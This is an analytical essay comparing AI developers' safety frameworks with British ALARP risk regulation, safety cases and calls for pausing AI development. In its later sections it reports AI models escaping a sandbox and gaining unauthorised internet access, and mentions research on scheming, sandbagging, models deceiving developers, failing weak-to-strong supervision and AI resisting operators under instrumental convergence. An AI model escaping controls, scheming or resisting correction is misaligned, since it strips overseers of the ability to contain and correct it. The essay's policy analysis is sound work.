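Even a long record without a disaster would be only weak evidence that the risk is low enough. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 million years without an extinction to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 100 million. Aviation engineers face a milder form of this problem. They cannot fly a new design for billions of hours, so they calculate the chance of a crash from the failure rates of the aircraft's parts. Koessler and colleagues hope that data on near misses and small-scale harm could help estimate the risk from AI in a similar way, but they concede that researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail.

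Researchers have begun to build the models that such calculations need. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites 2025 work by Caputo, Murray, Wisakanto and their colleagues on numerical risk tiers and models of particular scenarios as guidance for setting better capability thresholds. This work has not led to an agreed limit. Engels and colleagues modelled how well weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones, and in three of their four simplified games the supervision usually failed when the gap in ability was large. They do not offer this result as an estimate of the Compton constant, which would require more realistic tests.

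Attackers adapt, unlike pumps or pressure vessels, which makes the risk harder to estimate. In the cyberattack example, the weaker model passed because it only slightly improved 20 groups' chances of success. If it also encouraged ten more groups to try, the yearly chance of a successful attack would rise to about 3.5%, and the increase would be three times the permitted amount. The model's results on hacking tests would still be the same. Intelligence agencies may know how many groups are likely to try, while developers know what their models can do, so neither can estimate the risk well alone.

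These calculations also exclude people who would never be born. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time, each living 80 years. Extinction would then prevent about 100 trillion future lives, and the one-in-a-million reduction would be worth £200 trillion instead of £16 billion. Discounting would greatly reduce this figure, but HSE is wary of discounting over more than 50 years. Analysts can justify almost any precaution if they count future people in full, but leaving them out means treating extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

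Neither calculation accounts for who agreed to the risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, with a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two members of their family. The passenger can refuse, and people who live near a chemical plant can at least petition a local authority. Most people exposed to a catastrophe from AI, however, live outside the countries where the main developers work and have no vote there. Many would also benefit from the technology, including through scientific advances and other benefits that company revenue would not capture. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limit, but a national regulator would still be deciding for people it does not represent.

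A numerical limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. If an analyst divides a biological attack into five stages and halves the probability of each, the final estimate falls by a factor of 32, though no single change looks dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each stage to separate assessors, including outsiders, and having regulators check the results or make their own estimates. These safeguards would make deliberate bias harder, but honest assessors might still disagree widely.

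When a risk estimate is uncertain, HSE usually makes the firm use the cautious end of its range. This works when the range covers a factor of three or ten, but current estimates of AI risk vary much more widely. If a regulator used the highest, no developer could release a frontier model under any limit in the table, and if it used the lowest, almost any developer could.

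## How AI developers decide that a risk is low enough

AI developers decide whether a risk is low enough by following safety frameworks that they write themselves. They assess what a model can do and how well their safeguards work, but they do not state how likely a catastrophe must be before they hold the model back. METR, a group that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

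### From a severe harm to a decision

In most frameworks, the developer names a severe harm, decides which capability would make it much more likely, tests its models for that capability, adds safeguards and then judges the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, shows how this works for biological weapons. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the document remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

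OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a capability closely only if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm and testers can measure the capability. The harm must also be one that people could not cause in the same way without frontier AI, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas meet these conditions: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

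A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could make one without human help once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI tests whether a model can help with five stages of a biological attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, but reaching that score only indicates that the model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers all the evidence and can ask for more, such as a laboratory study.

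OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High. Its staff list the ways the harm could still happen, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the residual risk. The committee then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

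Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in a similar way but adds "alert thresholds", which should warn staff before a model reaches a critical level. If a model is below every capability level in the framework, Google DeepMind automatically deems its risk acceptable. Under ALARP, by contrast, a British firm must take any reasonably practicable precaution even when its risks are already low.

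Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer gives a fixed list of safeguards for each future capability level. The company found such lists "overly rigid". It now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing.

### The words for "low enough"

Each company uses different words for the point at which it may go ahead.

| Developer and version | Test for the remaining risk | Who decides |
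|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Whether the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Whether the increase in the likelihood of harm is down to "an acceptable level" | An internal governance body |

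OpenAI's wording is the closest to ALARP, because "minimize" suggests that a developer should keep reducing risk. But "sufficiently" allows the developer to stop at some point, which the framework does not define. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the standard for High models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

Google DeepMind more openly weighs safety measures against their effect on innovation, describing its approach as proportionate and as "balancing safety with innovation". For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a moderate level of security because the harm to innovation from stricter security is probably not warranted. A British firm could make a similar argument under ALARP, but it would have to show that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Google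 DeepMind gives no ratio for this trade-off, so outsiders cannot tell whether it gives safety more weight. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

Anthropic's test resembles HSE's question of whether an activity's benefits make its risk tolerable, but a British firm must also satisfy ALARP. Anthropic also recommends a stricter test for the whole industry, under which developers would need "a strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

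Suppose, using invented figures, that a model could help terrorists carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people, and the developer's safeguards have cut the chance of this to 1 in 1,000 a year. A further filter would halve that chance and cost £20 million a year. If a regulator had set a fixed limit of 1 in 500 a year, the developer would already comply and could refuse the filter. The filter would prevent an average of 2.5 deaths a year, a benefit worth about £5 million, so it would cost four times its benefit. ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10 would require the developer to add it. Because of the missing definitions, the developer could defend either decision under any of the three frameworks.

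### Precaution in classifying a model

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring it out. OpenAI therefore treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can use a cautious upper estimate of its true score instead.

OpenAI has also treated models as High in biology or cybersecurity without proof that they had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, this way as a precaution against cyberattacks. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it classified Astra as its first Critical model in that field.

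A cautious assumption matters most at the Critical level, where OpenAI's framework can require a halt to development. If OpenAI waited for proof that a model had reached that level, it could continue development for as long as its tests remained inconclusive. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes a similar approach to suspected carcinogens. OpenAI has paused some of its work on advanced models.

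Anthropic shifted the burden of proof in 2024, when it began to require a positive case that each model was far enough below its thresholds. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out crossing this threshold, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

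Caution of this kind affects which rules apply to a model but does not determine how good the safeguards must be, so a developer could classify a model cautiously and then accept weak safeguards.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained something like HSE's upper limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped this pledge in February 2026.

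Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

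Its current commitments depend on what its rivals do:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed those rivals' reduction of risk, with delays if necessary |
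| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay if one close rival has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic cannot tell how good its rivals' safeguards are. With several companies at the frontier, at least one of these conditions may usually hold. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and says it would strongly consider doing so, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

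The first two commitments in the table also depend on the definition of "highly capable", as does the rule on when Anthropic must have outsiders review its risk reports. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and its board can change it. Under the July version, AI could dramatically speed up research without crossing the threshold if other factors slowed progress by as much.

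The old pledge was also less firm than it sounded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points to a clause in the 2025 version that already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection.

### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already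 released one.

Google DeepMind considers other companies' public models when it judges the risk of misuse. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if equally capable public models have few safeguards. It may also accept a level of security because others apply the same level to similar models.

HSE does not let a firm defend its practices by pointing to its competitors in this way. For example, a factory cannot justify leaving its presses unguarded by showing that the factory next door does the same.

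For misuse, though, the developers have a better argument than this comparison suggests. Under ALARP, a measure's benefit is only the harm it prevents. If terrorists blocked by one company's filter would switch to a rival's model, the filter prevents little harm, and its cost may be grossly disproportionate. The argument fails for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, because a rival's misaligned model does not make a company's own model any safer. Google DeepMind lists rivals' models among the factors it may consider for misuse, but leaves them out of its list for misalignment.

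When developers tie their safety standards to their competitors', one developer's weak safeguards can also lower the others' standards. Suppose one developer blocks 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks 60%. If the first developer only had to do better than the rival, it could drop to 61%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

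HSE avoids the problem by applying the same legal standard to every firm. Anthropic favours a similar solution for AI, in which third parties would decide whether each developer's safety argument was adequate.

### What a safety case contains

Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

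A safety case has four parts, which a developer might fill in as follows for a model that knows a great deal about biology:

- **Objectives:** the claim the developer has to establish, for example that releasing the model will not raise the yearly chance of a biological attack by more than a stated amount.
- **Arguments:** the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The developer might argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, that safeguards would stop an attacker, or that the model would not attempt harm.
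- **Evidence:** test results, records of attempts to defeat the safeguards, and expert opinion.
- **Scope:** the model, users and setting that the case covers. A case for a chatbot with filters would not cover the same model once anyone could download it and remove them.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety at the University of York, think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly start after training, when the developer looks for dangerous behaviour and reports that it found none. Feakins and colleagues want the case to start before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would cover early decisions such as whether to keep information about weapons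 out of the training data.

They also find gaps in the reasoning. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack is followed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence supports the claim. This matters because a model might fail at every attack it is tested on and still succeed at one the testers did not think of.

In the paper's example, the main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. The paper divides the possible catastrophes into two hazards: a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers. For each hazard, it lists controls during development, at release and afterwards, with evidence for each control.

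Another AI safety researcher, Greenblatt, objects that safety cases make people reason badly, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Safety engineers call this problem "paper safety", in which a firm writes the case to justify a decision it has already made. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence of risk throughout development. This describes well how the method should work, but a developer that writes and judges its own case has an obvious reason to look only for evidence that its system is safe.

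In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases for training. This would address part of the York group's criticism, because a developer would have to consider the dangers before it had a finished model to sell. But Feakins and colleagues also oppose writing a separate safety case for each stage, because decisions made during training affect which safeguards will work after release.

### Whether ALARP can handle unlimited harm

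A safety case still needs a standard for how much risk may remain, and Feakins and colleagues suggest ALARP. They see a problem with multiplying probability by severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, so if a release had even a negligible chance of causing one, the calculation would rate a nearly safe model as badly as a very dangerous one. They say ALARP eases this problem because a developer might release a model once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement in safety.

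Under ALARP, a developer considers how much each further measure would reduce the risk, rather than the total risk. If no remaining measure would reduce the risk, the developer has met the test, however terrible the possible harm. But if the possible harm is infinite, a measure that reduces its probability even slightly has an infinite benefit, and no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to that. The developer would then have to take every such measure, including not releasing the model.

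Putting a very large but finite value on preventing extinction helps only a little. If preventing each of eight billion deaths is worth £2 million and the disproportion factor is 10, a developer would have to accept a delay costing £1 billion if the delay cut the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 160 million, a change too small for anyone to measure.

ALARP works better for the less extreme failures that Feakins and colleagues discuss. For example, they cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. A training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could compare the cost of such a method with the measured improvement, provided the tests reflected how the model behaves in use.

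For a possible catastrophe, an upper limit like the one in HSE's framework would matter more than the ALARP test. Feakins and colleagues accept that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, but do not propose a limit.

### An assessment of twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined what twelve frameworks commit their developers to do. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria were divided into four groups of equal weight. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others checked it for consistency. A promise that a company "will" act scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" acting.

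Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The last row of the table shows what a developer would score if it matched the highest-scoring developer on each criterion.

| | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
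| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Median of the twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best answers combined | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

Developers could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but this would do much less to improve how they analyse and evaluate risk, including how they decide how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that no framework stated a risk limit that combined probability and severity, and that none set a measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could bypass them. No developer scored above 50% for its commitment to halt development if its safeguards proved inadequate.

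The scores are based on companies' documents, so they can be a poor guide to how the companies behave. A company with careful staff but a short framework would score badly, and a company could score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Companies also earn points for having a threshold, even one set too high to catch a dangerous model. The ranking depends partly on these scoring choices. Meta scored 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but another assessor, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta only 5%.

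Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, from before the company dropped its pledge to pause.

Developers can fairly object that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their standards. Stelling and colleagues accept this and describe their benchmark as aspirational. Google DeepMind says its assessments will often be partly subjective because the science is still developing. Anthropic dropped some fixed tests because they might miss new dangers or be too cautious.

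These are good reasons for developers to keep their methods flexible, but they do not explain why the frameworks set no limit on the risk itself. HSE set an upper limit on the risk of death without prescribing how each plant should meet it. A limit for AI would be much harder to check, but the public would at least know what a developer considers too dangerous. OpenAI has already defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and would only have to add how likely that harm must be for the company to hold a model back.

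## Precaution as a reason to slow or stop AI development

Under their own safety frameworks, AI developers keep building more capable models unless they judge a particular risk too high. Some researchers want to reverse this default so that nobody builds AI far beyond human abilities until someone has shown that it is safe.

Advocates of slowing or stopping AI development argue that if people lost control of an AI system more intelligent than themselves, they might never regain it, so developers could not learn from the disaster. Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on the probability of this, since estimates run from almost nothing to 90%. The companies that create the risk also collect the revenue and know most about their models, while the rest of the world shares the danger without having agreed to it. Advocates therefore think the burden of proof should fall on the companies to show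 that their systems are safe.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing to 50 km/h would not avert the danger and that the driver has to stop. The comparison works if the driver learns nothing by going slower. People who want a slowdown rather than a stop think researchers would use the extra time to find out where the danger begins.

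Taleb's rule for risks of ruin would support stopping AI development. Gardiner's conditions for maximin fit less well, because they require that people care little about the gains they would forgo, and many people care a great deal about the gains they expect from AI.

### Whether international law requires states to act

Three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong think states already have a legal duty to deal with the risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, reason as follows:

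1. Scientists disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers threats of this kind.
3. The principle requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
4. Under the right to life in human rights law, states must therefore regulate the companies that develop AI.

The risk is not zero, but that alone does little to justify precaution, since the court in the Pfizer case required more than conjecture. A 2022 survey gives Druzin and colleagues better support. Over a third of the AI researchers surveyed said that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Druzin and colleagues also recall the argument small island states made about climate change in 1991, when the science was less settled. Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive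 proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

The claim that the principle covers AI is weaker. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to the WTO's food safety rules, which extend precaution from the environment to health. They also cite opposing authorities in their footnotes. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst thinks general international law confines the principle to the environment, and a WTO panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. Druzin and colleagues reply that environmental law has always aimed to protect people. That is a good reason for states to extend the principle to AI, but it doesn't show that they have. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding treaty on AI, does not specifically address extinction.

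Druzin and colleagues rely on several rulings to argue that states must act. In 2011 a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated the right to private and family life, partly because it had not seriously evaluated certain industrial risks or told the public about them. EU courts have required authorities to respond when serious scientific information suggests that a new product may harm health. But the mining case concerned duties that states had accepted by treaty, and the European courts have no authority over the United States or China, where the leading AI developers work.

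Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction, so they are often hard to use against harm that crosses borders. This matters less for extinction, which would kill a country's own citizens too. The greater difficulty is that a duty to protect life does not specify what a government must do. A state that tested models and shared information about accidents could claim to have met that duty.

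The rulings best support a duty to investigate a plausible catastrophe, inform the public and cooperate with other states. In the *MOX Plant* case, a dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom over a nuclear fuel plant, the law of the sea tribunal said that "prudence and caution" required the two states to exchange information about the risks. These duties do not oblige a state to halt AI development. Druzin and colleagues do not call for a halt, because they think the benefits of AI are too great to forgo.

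### Loss of control and HSE's trigger

HSE's two conditions for precaution are good reason to expect serious harm and too much uncertainty for a normal assessment. Loss of control over AI probably meets both.

The best-known theory of how the harm would come about is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "instrumental convergence". An AI system would be more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stayed switched on, kept that goal unchanged and gained more resources. A sufficiently capable system might therefore resist its operators even if it wasn't built to harm anyone. One weak point in the theory, which Druzin and colleagues accept, is that a self-improving AI system might run into diminishing returns before it became uncontrollable.

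Two incidents at OpenAI reported in 2026 make it harder to maintain the 2024 objection by the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, that California's proposed safety law dealt with "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI delayed training again in September because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

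In these incidents, AI systems defeated controls their developer had set, an early step in the feared sequence. OpenAI could still stop its training runs, and the incidents do not show that a system would permanently escape human control.

Researchers also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says models cannot yet build their successors on their own but may soon be able to.

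An assessor can measure how often a model breaks out of a particular test environment, and could handle that risk through ordinary risk management. A permanent loss of control has never happened, so nobody can measure how often it occurs or handle the risk in the same way.

Once the trigger is met, HSE would still have to decide how to respond, by choosing a scenario and looking for controls that deal with it. If a model escapes and its developer recaptures it, better isolation and monitoring may be enough. If nobody ever regains control, there may be no adequate known precaution, and HSE considers a ban when that is so.

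Informed people disagree mostly about which of these scenarios to plan for. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" by making the right choices (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but does not agree that they would do the same for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

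### What delay would cost

Opponents of a pause say that delay would also lead to deaths. Amodei agrees, although he wants a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

This argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the chance of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a year's delay would lead to roughly six million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would accept the delay if a year of safety research removed even a hundredth of that risk, but someone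 who puts it at 0.01% would refuse even if the research removed all of it.

The same calculation does not justify a delay if rivals keep going, because the delay then leads to deaths without making anyone safer. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei writes that US companies at the frontier are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland, by contrast, wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as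 it could without losing to China.

Critics also say that rules against hypothetical harms protect leading companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that large developers can afford many lawyers and would write the rules to keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who could shut AI down.

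Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. A start-up would therefore face the rules only once it caught up, but that is also when it would threaten the incumbents. Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but Lifland expects disputed judgement calls whatever the process, because the science of risk assessment is so poor. Lifland would still rather have the government make those calls than have companies assess their own products.

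### The innovation principle and rules for applications

Some opponents of precaution counter it with an "innovation principle". *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes to AI, places the two at opposite ends of the debate, with precaution meaning strict limits on experimentation and the innovation principle meaning as little regulation as possible. The innovation principle proposed in Europe in 2013 was much milder.

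*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that regulators developed their precautionary methods for older "big data" systems and that these methods do not suit the large language models behind chatbots. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case instead of adopting general rules for AI.

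This approach has clear advantages for a chatbot that gives medical advice. A health regulator knows what harm bad advice can do, can compare the chatbot with doctors, and can leave alone a chatbot that plans holidays. The approach works less well for dangers that arise before anyone has chosen an application. The model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox was unreleased, so a regulator who waited for a product would have had nothing to regulate. A system that can improve itself could also do most of its harm inside the company that built it.

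### Counting both kinds of mistake

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto argues that the two principles need not conflict. He considers only their weak forms, which require a regulator to count the harm of wrongly blocking a technology as well as the harm of wrongly allowing it. He compares them using signal detection theory, a method for choosing between two possible mistakes when the evidence is unclear.

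His model uses the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The regulator should block the technology if the ratio is small and allow it if the ratio is large. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor, for example by allowing a limited trial.

In a hypothetical example, an AI system for hospitals would bring £10 billion of benefits if it is safe and do £100 billion of harm if it is dangerous. A trial in a few hospitals would reveal which it is, but would delay £1 billion of benefits if the system is safe and do £5 billion of harm if it is not.

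| Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected cost of blocking | Expected cost of allowing | Ratio of blocking to allowing | Expected cost of a trial | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | £9.95 billion | £0.5 billion | 19.9 | £1.02 billion | Allow |
| 10% | £9 billion | £10 billion | 0.9 | £1.4 billion | Trial |
| 80% | £2 billion | £80 billion | 0.025 | £4.2 billion | Block |

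With these figures, the regulator should allow the system if the ratio is above 9.5, block it if the ratio is below about 0.06, and hold a trial otherwise. Supporters of precaution and supporters of innovation would make the same decision if they agreed on the inputs.

Kaivanto does not think trials of this kind suit foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend. Such a model has so many uses that nobody can credibly estimate the cost of a wrong decision. A trial may also fail to contain the harm. If the hospital system could escape the trial and do the full £100 billion of damage, the trial's expected cost at a 10% risk would rise from £1.4 billion to £10.9 billion. That is more than the cost of either allowing or blocking the system, so the regulator should block it.

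For extinction, the choice depends almost entirely on the probability. Suppose advanced AI would bring benefits worth £100 trillion if all went well, and each of eight billion deaths counts as a loss of £2 million. If a trial is not an option, the regulator should block the technology when the chance of extinction is above about 0.6%. Halving the value placed on a life would raise the limit only to about 1.2%. Prominent researchers' estimates range from far below 0.6% to far above 1.2%. Kaivanto's method removes much of the conflict between the weak principles, but people who disagree about the risk will still disagree about whether to block the technology.

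### Calls for a pause or a slowdown

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, but the companies did not pause. In October 2025, it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This is a strong form of precaution, because development would stay banned until others were convinced it was safe.

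Later calls were mostly for a slower pace, including the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay that September. Amodei asked companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He also wanted them to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls.

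On 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would, among other things, require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could also block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not say where the thresholds should be. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

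The US government has refused to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI. His administration did agree to an incident hotline with China and a voluntary accord with developers that encouraged independent evaluation. Lotz reports that demands for new restrictions are growing in Washington, where the balance of power will soon shift.

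### Which pauses were precautionary

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public. For 14 days after training such a model, it will not use that model to make future ones more capable.

| Step in 2026 | Reason given | Judgement |
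|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in August | A model had escaped its sandbox | Response to a failure |
| OpenAI's delay in September | A model had gained unauthorised internet access | Response to a failure |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | Better security and alignment; no incident | Mostly precaution |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | It needs to get better at detecting misuse | Ordinary caution |
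| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Models may soon be able to build their successors | Precaution |

OpenAI's pauses were partly precautionary, because the company was also guarding against worse failures by more capable models. But it acted only after its controls had failed. Anthropic's delay is closer to precaution in the legal sense, because Amodei says no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. But the delay was partly meant to stop thieves from copying the model, and companies already understand the danger of theft.

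Outsiders cannot fully check Anthropic's account. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The announcement also came eleven days after the company's shares began trading. But Anthropic's October share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

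Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security weaknesses, according to UNN, and to move dozens of engineers to safety and security work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research on more capable models, which would make up for some of the lost time. Meanwhile, Google has released four frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker.

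Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, that would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay it by about two months. These are middle values from very uncertain forecasts, but even the longest delay is far shorter than the years Lifland thinks researchers need.
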